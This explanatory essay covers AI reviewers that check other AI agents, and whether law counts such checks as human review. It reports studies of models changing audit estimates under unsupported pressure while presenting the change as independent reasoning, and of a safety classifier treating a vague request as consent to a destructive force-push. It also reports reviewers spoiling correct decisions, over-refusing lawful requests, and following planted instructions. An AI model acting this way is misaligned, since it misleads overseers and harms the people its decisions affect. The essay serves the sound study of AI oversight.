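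People also make some different errors from AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that human and AI code reviewers detect partly different bugs. However, the testers in Anthropic's experiment added little to auto mode.

### Evidence that the first AI did not have

Two AIs can make the same error because they rely on the same incomplete information, even if their models differ. If the carrier's scan is missing from the shop's file, a reviewer from any company will probably approve the refusal, because everything it can see supports it.

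*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested a similar situation in software. Ten models reviewed code that agents had built on assumptions that no longer held, alongside correct versions of the same code. Lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong versions. Strict reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct versions. Each of the ten models judged both versions correctly in only 4 to 19 per cent of pairs. The strict reviewers caught more errors mainly because they rejected more code, whether it was correct or not.

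A reviewer can instead collect its own evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent cannot declare its own work finished. A separate evaluator reads the database, version history and web statistics without relying on the agent's account. In the shop, such a reviewer would look up the parcel in the carrier's tracking system and find that it had arrived nine days late.

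Tools that run tests provide new evidence too. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared ways to check coding agents' work. Asking the agent to recheck its own work at the end improved results only modestly for the added cost. Separate critics that ran their own tests improved results in all four designs and on both sets of tasks, and raised the cost by at most 25 per cent. In the paper's examples, the critic tried a case the agent had overlooked and returned a failing test, which the agent used to correct the code.

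A failing test gives people something they can check for themselves. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed plausible but wrong code changes, and 216 of their 232 rejections included either a concrete input and its result or the output of a command. In another 163 reviews, the model described a specific problem but approved the change anyway, while in 106 it raised no concern. An organisation that records only the final approval may therefore lose a useful warning.

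Another remedy is to ask the reviewer a question that directs it to the evidence, such as "On what date did the parcel arrive, and which document shows it?" A reviewer asked "Is this refusal consistent with the policy?" may accept the delivery date in the summary and repeat the first model's calculation.

Experiments offer only limited support for this remedy. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) compared open-ended AI review with tests written in advance to state what a program should do. Four models from three families were given five bugs that required specialist knowledge to detect, and detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the bug and the model. In an earlier run, Claude alone reviewed one function five times. Each time it objected to the order of the data, missed the wrong calculation method and declared the code correct. The prepared tests had an unfair advantage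 because they targeted the exact bugs. The results show that the right test can expose a mistake, but not that an organisation would think to write it.

### When checking is easier than deciding

Defenders of AI review can reply that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a reviewer should make fewer errors than the model it reviews. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) supports this with experiments in which models were typically better at picking a good answer from several candidates than at producing one.

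A lower error rate in the reviewer helps even if its errors are strongly correlated with those of the first AI, because every wrong decision it lets through is one of its own errors. If the shop's reviewer were wrong on 1 per cent of the 10,000 cases, at most 100 of the 500 wrong decisions could get through, whereas at 5 per cent all 500 could.

Checking a decision is easier than making it when a quick procedure settles the question, such as running a program or looking up a tracking number. It is not much easier when the reviewer has to repeat the original judgement, for example about whether a medical claim is true or what an ambiguous rule means. When the reviewer picks the best of several answers instead of approving a single one, differences between the answers can also point to an error.

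Omissions are especially hard to catch. A reviewer can quickly confirm that 36 days passed between the scheduled delivery and the customer's request. But it will only discover that the scheduled date is the wrong one to count from if it searches the file as thoroughly as the first model should have.

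## What leads an AI reviewer to give way or to overrule wrongly?

An AI reviewer can recognise a problem and still let it through, because it mistakes a vague remark for permission or because someone disagrees with its verdict. It can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one. In two experiments from autumn 2026, several models changed a defensible accounting estimate when a superior merely called it too high or too low, and two small models made most of the correct decisions they were free to overrule wrong. These failures depend on what other people or agents tell the reviewer and on how much power it has, unlike errors that two AIs share without any contact.

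### Misread consent

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that Claude Code's classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch on the shared server and can erase earlier work. The classifier identified the force-push but treated the request as permission for it. The user could just as well have wanted a tidier description or fewer leftover test files.

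The classifier can also treat an earlier approval as covering more than it did. A user who let the agent delete one test database hasn't agreed to let it delete the next one. In both situations, the classifier finds something that looks like approval and doesn't check whether it covers everything the action would do. Anthropic has tried to fix the problem with different instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix so far have outweighed the benefits.

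In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers understand permission. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation, such as a refund, in four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission. Two versions are lawful and two are forbidden, so a reviewer can't pass by treating all refunds as risky. Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. Three others each approved 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 lawful ones.

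Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 99.1 per cent of them correctly. In its only wrong approval, it let Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. AI reviewers can miss real consent as well as infer it wrongly. Safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused 174 of the 767 lawful requests, including Diana's request to see an expense claim that she had submitted herself.

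### Pressure from colleagues

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested whether models give way when someone disagrees with them without offering a reason. The model plays a senior associate at an outside accounting firm that is auditing a company's figures. It reviews the company's work, and its superior at the firm reviews the model's work.

In one of the six cases, a fictional manufacturer has set aside $850,000 to cover customers who may not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2 million. The other cases concern similar estimates, and the company's figure is always below what the team expected. The model reads the company's explanation, which comes with supporting documents in half the trials, and gives its own estimate.

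The model then receives a message saying that someone considers its estimate too high or too low, has no further information to offer and wants the model to reconsider. That person is the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). A neutral message, which only asks the model to confirm or revise its answer, shows how much the estimate would change without an objection. Wang analysed 9,050 follow-ups across eight models, some tested at several levels of reasoning, for a total of twelve settings.

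The table shows, for seven of the twelve settings, the percentage of trials in which the estimate changed. Each figure for the partner, the colleague and the CFO is based on 36 trials.

| Model | Neutral message | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Colleague: "too high" | Colleague: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
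| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 17 | 94 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 11 | 44 | 14 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8 | 75 | 100 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25 | 94 | 100 | 56 | 81 | 42 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 8 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 94 | 8 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | 44 | 92 | 100 | 83 | 92 | 33 | 19 |

The partner's opinion moved the estimate significantly more than the neutral message in nine of the twelve settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's opinions each did so in seven. The GPT-6 models and Opus rarely lowered an estimate under pressure but often raised it, which is the cautious direction in an audit. Most of the other models moved whichever way the challenger wanted.

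Auditing standards don't count an unsupported opinion as evidence, so by that standard the estimates should not have moved. The models did respond to evidence, since the supporting documents moved the first estimate significantly towards the company's figure in every setting but one. When the GPT-6 models and Opus later raised an estimate under pressure, they usually returned to about the audit team's expectation, so a partner's unsupported opinion could undo an adjustment based on documents. But the cases have no correct answer, so the study measures how far the estimates moved, not whether they got worse.

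The written reasons make this kind of yielding hard to detect. A model that changed its estimate usually recalculated the figure from the case file, and in most cases its explanation didn't mention the challenger. If the partner thinks the estimate is too low and the model raises it, anyone who reads only the final explanation will see what looks like an independent calculation supporting the partner. Wang concludes that the two checks then "collapse into one", because the agent has presented the partner's opinion as its own reasoning.

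Wang expects the same problem when AI agents review each other, but the experiment didn't include such pairs. One agent may simply defer to the other, and the record would show this as agreement. One proposed remedy, which Wang also didn't test, is to instruct the agent to treat any unsupported challenge as a request for evidence.

### Pressure from the client

When the client's CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it, while Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter. The outside reviewer influenced the models at least as much as the colleague did, so their responses seem to have depended on whether the person had a stake in the result rather than on whether the person was an insider.

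Wang also tried inducements. In some messages the partner added that the model was the front runner for promotion. In others the CFO mentioned that the company would soon be hiring and was impressed with the model's work. For comparison, Wang used messages with an irrelevant remark of similar length, such as a note that a meeting had moved to Thursday.

The inducements made the models move less towards the challenger's view than the irrelevant remarks did, by 5.8 per cent of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's expectation. The share of trials in which the model escalated the matter rose by 41 percentage points, and the share in which it named a threat to independence rose by 59 points. Opus named the CFO's job hint as a threat in every trial and escalated 97 per cent of them. Sonnet named it in 89 per cent but escalated only 19 per cent, so recognising an improper offer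 didn't always lead a model to report it.

The fall in yielding is less certain than the rise in escalation, because both hints also praised the model, and in an earlier version of the test a remark that only praised the audit file also reduced yielding. The hints were mild, and Wang didn't test an explicit offer or a client who argued the point.

### When the reviewer has only one side's account

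The models in Wang's study had the audit team's own figure to compare with the client's. Models without such a comparison did much worse in Balakavi (2026), *Persuaded, Not Informed*. Balakavi took 100 sales calls from a public benchmark and asked models whether each deal could go ahead. In 31 of the calls, the sales representative claimed the order fitted the customer's budget or schedule when the seller's records showed it didn't. In one, the representative promised installation in one day when company policy required three, and the order was $1,400 over budget.

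Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, read only the transcripts and accepted between 87 and 97 per cent of the false claims. The claims were part of the material, and the models had nothing to check them against. The representative wasn't pressing the models to change their minds.

An AI reviewer that reads only another agent's summary is in the same position. In the refund case, it could confirm only that the summary is consistent with itself. Even an honest agent that overlooked the carrier's scan when it made the decision will leave the scan out of its summary, so the summary is least reliable when review matters most. Anthropic's classifier doesn't depend on the agent's account because it never receives the agent's prose.

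An AI reviewer can still overrule wrongly when it has the relevant records. When Balakavi gave GPT-4o-mini the price list and installation policy, it found more of the bad deals but also objected to many good ones, and its share of fully correct answers fell from 41 to 18 per cent. The share rose to 85 per cent when the model only extracted facts, such as quantities and the customer's budget, and ordinary code compared them with the records.

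Newer models gained less from this division of work. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76 per cent when it made the comparison itself and 80 per cent when code did. The sample of 31 false claims is small. Balakavi also works for AmpUp, which has a commercial interest in such systems. The method requires an exact rule, such as the shop's 30-day limit, which would work if the model extracted the actual delivery date and not the scheduled one.

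### When review spoils correct decisions

A reviewer that objects too readily can leave an organisation with more errors than it had before. The net value of a reviewer is the number of errors it corrects minus the number of correct decisions it spoils. Suppose a reviewer examines N decisions, of which a share e is wrong. If it corrects a share c of the wrong decisions and spoils a share s of the right ones, its net value is

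N × [e × c − (1 − e) × s].

When only 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, c, the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects, must be more than 19 times s, the share of right decisions it spoils, for the net value to be positive. The careful shop employee in the earlier example corrected 40 of 50 wrong refusals but spoiled 95 of 950 right ones, for a net value of −55.

The shop might still want that employee, because net value counts every error equally. If wrongly keeping a customer's money is more than about 2.4 times as bad as paying an unnecessary refund (95 divided by 40), the review does more good than harm. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the two errors separate weights for this reason. It also warns against judging an agent only by how much good work it spoils, since an agent that ignored all criticism would score perfectly.

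Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured how much the harm depends on the reviewer's authority. A model had to choose one of seven policies for a group of people with different preferences. The policy had to respect a limit that protected one member and, within that limit, suit the whole group best. A second copy of the model then reviewed the choice.

Ali applied two rules to each review. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under what Ali calls an evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer showed that the original choice broke the limit and that the replacement didn't. Software checked this evidence against the task's data.

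When Ali gave the reviewers 96 correct choices, broad authority spoiled 85 of them with Qwen3-8B and also 85 with Mistral-Small-24B. The evidence gate spoiled none, since a correct choice never breaks the limit. In another test, the models made their own initial choices in the 96 tasks, with these results:

| Model and rule | Right before review | Errors corrected | Correct choices spoiled | Net value | Right after review |
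|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, broad authority | 8 | 2 | 7 | −5 | 3 |
| Qwen, evidence gate | 8 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 9 |
| Mistral, broad authority | 4 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| Mistral, evidence gate | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With broad authority, the Qwen reviewer corrected 2 errors and spoiled 7 of the 8 correct choices, for a net value of −5. Mistral's net value was positive even though it spoiled every correct choice, because there were only four. A reviewer that spoils correct choices at this rate would do great harm where 95 per cent of decisions are right.

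The evidence gate also prevents useful corrections. In a second set of tasks, on choosing public projects, Ali gave the reviewers 96 choices that met the requirements but weren't the best available. With broad authority, Qwen found the best option in 49 of them and Mistral in 84. The gate blocked all these improvements because the original choices broke no rule. But with broad authority, Qwen also wrongly changed 57 of 96 correct choices in the same tasks, and Mistral changed 39 (counts for these tasks are calculated from Ali's percentages).

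Ali then let the reviewers say explicitly whether to keep, replace or escalate each choice. Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices with worse ones. Neither model escalated any case, so a reviewer that can ask for help won't necessarily do so.

Ali's models are small and the tasks are artificial, but review can also introduce errors in stronger models. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to choose a computer-system design with the help of a flawed simulator and then review their own choice. Even the strongest models sometimes rejected a correct recommendation from the simulator. The review helped these models return to correct choices but led several of the others to make new errors.

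The damage from a wrong rejection also depends on whether the agent under review gives way. In the experiment with 100 maths problems in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a model that reviewed its own work rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. It then changed only 3 of them, all for the worse, and repeated the other 15. It also corrected 9 wrong answers, for a net gain of 6 correct answers. If it had abandoned all 18, it would have had a net loss of 9. The reviewer from another company wrongly rejected one correct answer, corrected 12 wrong ones and spoiled none. An agent that yields to every objection, as several of Wang's models nearly did with the partner, would not have this protection against a bad reviewer.

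Asking AI reviewers for more detail can make them wrongly overrule more often. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five language models and found that they often rejected correct code, and that asking them to explain the fault and propose a fix could sharply increase these false rejections. One remedy in the paper is to check the reviewer's objection by running the original code and the proposed fix through the same tests.

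A second reviewer can also help or harm, depending on the first. In Jing and colleagues' study of access requests, a request went ahead only if both reviewers approved it. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to a weaker model prevented 260 of the weaker model's 261 wrong approvals and blocked 8 more lawful requests, a net value of +252. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B prevented one wrong approval and blocked 171 more lawful requests, a net value of −170.

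### Which of these failures people share

People also give way to superiors. Wang cites a classic experiment in which auditors were more willing to approve a seriously misstated balance after a superior told them to. A human or AI reviewer who sees only a summary depends on whoever wrote it.

Other pressures seem to affect people and models differently. In earlier research, client pressure led human auditors to propose smaller corrections, while most of Wang's models didn't move towards the client's position at all. Peer pressure had no significant effect on human auditors' willingness to approve the misstated balance, but it moved most of the models. These comparisons are tentative because no human auditors took Wang's test and the earlier studies used different tasks.

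Some failures are mostly specific to AI reviewers. An AI reviewer may follow instructions planted in the material under review, which a person would usually recognize as out of place. It may also fail to produce a usable answer. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to report its findings in a fixed format, between 117 and 124 of its 160 reviews contained no decision the software could read. The software blocked the operation each time, so these failures would have looked like strict reviewing in a log that counted only blocked operations.

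A supplier's update can also change how readily every copy of a model gives way, even if the customer's instructions stay the same. Wang therefore recommends testing an agent's response to pressure before deployment and after each update.

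## Does the law count an AI agent's check as human review?

If a law requires a person to do the review, an AI agent's check probably doesn't count. The European, British and Californian rules on automated decisions all depend on whether a person considered the case and could change the outcome. An AI agent isn't a person, however well it checks. An employee who uses an agent to help with a file can still satisfy these rules, but one who only passes on the agent's answer probably can't. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an AI agent that did a human reviewer's work, so this answer is inferred from more general rules.

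Many decisions don't legally require a human reviewer. For example, a developer may usually let an AI approve a coding agent's commands, because few of those commands involve a decision about a person. Whether the law counts an AI's check as human review matters mainly for decisions about people's money, work, health or rights.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, which reproduces the official text, lists Article 22 as still in force in the EU but not in the United Kingdom.

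*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions, which let a company leave such a decision to software if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody objects. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this reading.

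A refused refund may not be serious enough for Article 22. According to Rijo, a decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract. The shop's refusal withholds money but doesn't remove the customer's right to it, and losing the price of a coat seldom affects anyone as much as being refused a loan. A customer might still successfully argue that Article 22 applies if the sum was large or they badly needed the money. Suppose, then, that it does apply.

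The shop would reply that an employee approved the decision, so it wasn't solely automated. The authorities anticipated this defence in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes their warning that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the review must be more than a token gesture. The person reviewing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

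An employee who pastes the file into a chatbot and clicks the button would probably fail this test. The guidelines expect the same person to have the authority to overturn the refusal and to consider the data. The employee may have that authority but hasn't considered the data, and the shop can't rely on the agent's processing instead, because the agent isn't a person with authority.

The shop could object that employees have always used tools. Nobody calls a decision automated because the person who made it used a calculator or a search function, and an agent that found the carrier's scan and showed it to the employee would improve the review. This is a good objection as long as the employee then judges the refusal, rather than just clicking to approve the agent's judgement.

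The shop gains little by showing that its agent is accurate, because Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the decision, not how many errors get through. One AI system checking another is still automated processing. A conscientious employee would keep the decisions outside Article 22 even if that employee often got refunds wrong.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a more demanding standard in its paper on human oversight, which defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. An employee whose involvement didn't improve the decisions would not meet that standard. But this is only a working definition, and the EDPS has no authority over the shop.

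### When following a score becomes the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

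Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, explains that the Court relied on the referring German court's description, which said that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as applying even where bank staff were involved, because they nearly always followed the score.

The same reasoning could apply to the refund. If the employee adopts the agent's "agree" in almost every case, a court could treat the automated answer as the decision and the employee's click as a formality. But the Court did not say how often someone must follow a score before they are drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement would not be conclusive, because the first model may usually be right. A court would also need to know how the employee reached those approvals.

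SCHUFA and the bank were also separate companies. If the bank had been the only one making a decision, the applicant could have asked it for an explanation it didn't have, and Article 22 would not have required SCHUFA, which had the explanation, to give it. No such gap exists when the shop runs both the model and the review, and the guidelines against token involvement already cover that case. The judgment would matter more if the shop bought its verdicts from an outside company that scores customers for many retailers, because that company might then be making automated decisions itself.

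A more recent case shows that a large fine can depend on whether a human had a role in the decision. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

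The Dutch data regulator treated Uber's decisions about drivers as fully automated, so the case doesn't establish how much a human reviewer must do. Uber says people are now involved and drivers can challenge a deactivation, according to *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026). If those people merely passed on an AI agent's answer, Uber could still face the objection that its decisions are fully automated.

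### The British test

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22A in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

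British law is also more permissive. A company may leave most significant decisions to software if it provides safeguards, although tighter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. A British shop could therefore let an AI decide refunds. It has less legal reason to pretend that a person decides, but it can't avoid the safeguards by recording an employee's name.

The ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains what it expects of a human reviewer in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation to record how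 the reviewer was involved.

The draft doesn't discuss AI reviewers directly, but several passages are relevant to them. If a person only enters data and the system then decides, the decision isn't a human one. An employee who pastes a file into a chatbot does little more than enter data. Designing or building the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because it happens long before any particular decision. So a manager who writes the agent's instructions, even a good one about late deliveries, isn't involved in the refusal of the coat.

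Spot-checks are also insufficient, because some decisions never receive one. If a person examines 50 refusals out of 1,000, the audit may improve the system, but the other 950 refusals remain automated decisions. Similarly, escalating the difficult cases to a person would make only those cases human decisions.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a similar split in recruitment, where some applications may receive meaningful involvement and others in the same process may receive none. In its example, a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected "by the click of a human hiring manager" because of a low automated score. An organisation therefore can't show that its whole review queue received meaningful involvement by pointing to the files that somebody read.

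Under the British draft, a system that only applies a rule set by a person, such as a list of accepted payment cards, isn't making its own decision. The shop could also rely on this, because its 30-day return period looks like such a rule. But the model had to work out from the file when the parcel arrived, and it used the wrong date. Working out the date resembles the evaluation of evidence that the ICO treats as a decision, though no example in the draft is close enough to settle the matter.

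None of these points is final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on 13 November, it still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". It must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, that code probably won't take effect before 2027.

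Ministers could settle the question sooner, because Article 22D allows them to make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify cases in which meaningful human involvement does or does not exist. A regulation could state that a person who relies on an AI reviewer's verdict isn't meaningfully involved, or set conditions under which they are.

### When the customer asks for a person

Human involvement takes place before a decision, but EU and British law also let the person affected by an automated decision ask for human intervention afterwards. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says this means a review by a human who could change the decision.

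Suppose the shop openly lets an AI decide refunds and the customer objects that the parcel arrived nine days late. Under the ICO's draft, a suitably qualified person must have access to the original facts and consider anything the customer adds, including the carrier's scan. The shop must act on the request within a month, or within three if the case is complex or the customer has made several requests.

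Passing the objection to another agent wouldn't provide this safeguard. An agent could retrieve the scan and calculate the correct date, perhaps faster than an employee, but the customer has a right to human intervention. Random audits don't satisfy the right either, because the customer must be able to request the review.

Under British law, replacing the human reviewer with an AI at this later stage is more serious. If the original review was only nominal, the decision counts as automated but may still be lawful with the right safeguards. If an AI also handles the customer's request for human intervention, one of those safeguards is missing.

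### Natural persons in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Refund decisions aren't on its list of high-risk uses, so these rules probably wouldn't protect the customer with the coat.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. In law, a natural person is a human being, so an AI agent cannot fill this role. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

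In most cases these articles don't require a person to approve each decision. A bank could let an AI reviewer check every loan application while trained employees supervise the whole system, and this might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. But each refusal could still be a solely automated decision, subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, because no person had considered that applicant.

Article 14(5) is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where requiring two confirmations is disproportionate under EU or national law.

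An AI agent can't be one of the two people. It is less clear whether both people may ask an agent to compare the faces. The text doesn't forbid them to use tools, but if both passed on the same agent's answer, the record would name two people when only one verification had taken place. The word "separately" suggests that this would not be enough.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until the December 2027 date, a job applicant or borrower in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR.

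### California's two approaches

Rijo reports that California's rules on what it calls automated decisionmaking technology received final approval in September 2025 and that businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. An ordinary refund is not on this list.

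California's test for human involvement resembles the European one, but its conditions are written into the rules. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who asked an agent for a verdict and entered it without reading it would fail the second condition, even with years of training and full authority to change the decision.

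California goes further for health insurance by specifying the reviewer's profession. Under a law in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

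An insurer therefore couldn't defend a denial by showing that a second AI had checked the first. It could let an agent organise the medical records, but a clinician who signed forty denials based on the agent's summaries would have trouble showing that they had considered each patient's circumstances. This law leaves less room for an AI reviewer than the others discussed here because it specifies who must decide and what they must consider.

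### What regulators have said about agents

The closest official statement comes from the ICO's call for evidence on AI agents, opened on 8 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, not just a single decision. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful involvement.

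Under this approach, the shop couldn't treat the employee's click alone as the decision. But the ICO was describing its current expectations while asking for evidence, and it didn't rule on an agent that replaces a reviewer. Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that guidance will follow in spring 2027.

The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the British act of 2025 nor the EU AI Act and its Omnibus expressly addresses AI agents. General rules on automated decisions still apply to agents, as they do to any software, but no clause specifies how much of a review a person may delegate to an agent.

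Some authorities accept or even expect that AI will monitor other AI. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq says that Singapore's framework for agentic AI treats monitoring agents, which watch other agents and escalate problems, as a basic expectation. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, says that at scale "monitoring may need to be continuous or performed by AI". Shankar quotes this view in a response to the Board and objects that people would then intervene only when the supervised system, or another AI, alerted them.

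These statements support using AI as an additional check, but they don't establish that an AI's approval satisfies a law that requires human approval. A bank could follow both the statements and such a law by having one agent watch another for faults and having a person decide the cases in which the law entitles applicants to a human decision.

### Evidence of who decided

An organisation that relies on human review should expect to prove that the review was genuine. In 2019, the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019).

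A name and a time in the approval log don't show that an employee genuinely assessed the decision. Better evidence would show what the employee opened, how long they spent on it, and whether their reasons mention facts that the AI's summary left out. An investigator could also compare the approvals with the usage logs of the company's AI tools. The following table applies this to a decision with significant effects.

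| What happened | Evidence that would point to it | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assisted and a person decided | The person opened the original documents, recorded their own reasons and sometimes departed from the AI's advice | Human decision in the EU and the UK |
| An AI decided and a person signed | Approvals follow the AI's answers within seconds, the documents stay unopened, and the reasons repeat the AI's text | Probably solely automated, despite the signature |
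| An AI decided alone | The log names an AI reviewer, or an agent acted under an employee's login while the employee was absent | Solely automated |

No single item in the table is conclusive. An experienced employee may need only seconds for a simple case, and a person can open a document without reading it. An agent working in the employee's browser can also open every document and write plausible reasons. According to Legal 500, the ICO therefore wants organisations to have a clear way to identify when an agent is operating and to be able to reconstruct what happened if it behaves unexpectedly.

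Customers can demand some of this information too. Rijo describes a February 2025 CJEU judgment (C-203/22) that requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision. A company that considers these a trade secret must submit that claim to the competent authority or court and can't simply refuse to explain. That May, an Austrian court relied on the judgment to give a credit agency four weeks to supply the missing explanation.

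This right is harder to use when an employee secretly delegates the review to an AI agent. The shop would tell the customer in good faith that an employee had reviewed the refusal, so the customer would have little reason to suspect an automated decision.

### Who answers for the result

The organisation remains responsible in all three situations. Under the GDPR, duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the refund case, the controller is the shop, whichever model or employee made the mistake. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes the ICO's position that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

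Consumer law supports the same conclusion. Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means* covers guidance from the CMA, the British consumer regulator, that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee. So the shop still owes the customer the refund if the coat came back in time, even if Article 22 doesn't apply. The shop's promise that an employee reviews each refusal could also mislead customers if agents do the reviewing. Whether that breaks the law would depend on the promise and its effect on customers.

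Suppliers may share responsibility. The ICO wants a broad reading of "controller", and Legal 500 reports the ICO's view that a company's decisions about protocols, permissions and access controls may indicate that it helps determine how the processing works. A supplier that decides what its agents can read and do might then have its own duties. The SCHUFA judgment could similarly give duties to a company that sells scores or verdicts. The shop could not assume in either case that its own duties had passed to the supplier.

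An employee who quietly uses a chatbot normally still acts for the shop, so the customer's claim is against the shop and not the employee. But the employee may have broken company rules, and pasting the customer's file into a private account may have sent personal data to a provider with which the shop has no agreement. That could be a separate breach of the GDPR even if the chatbot's answer was right.

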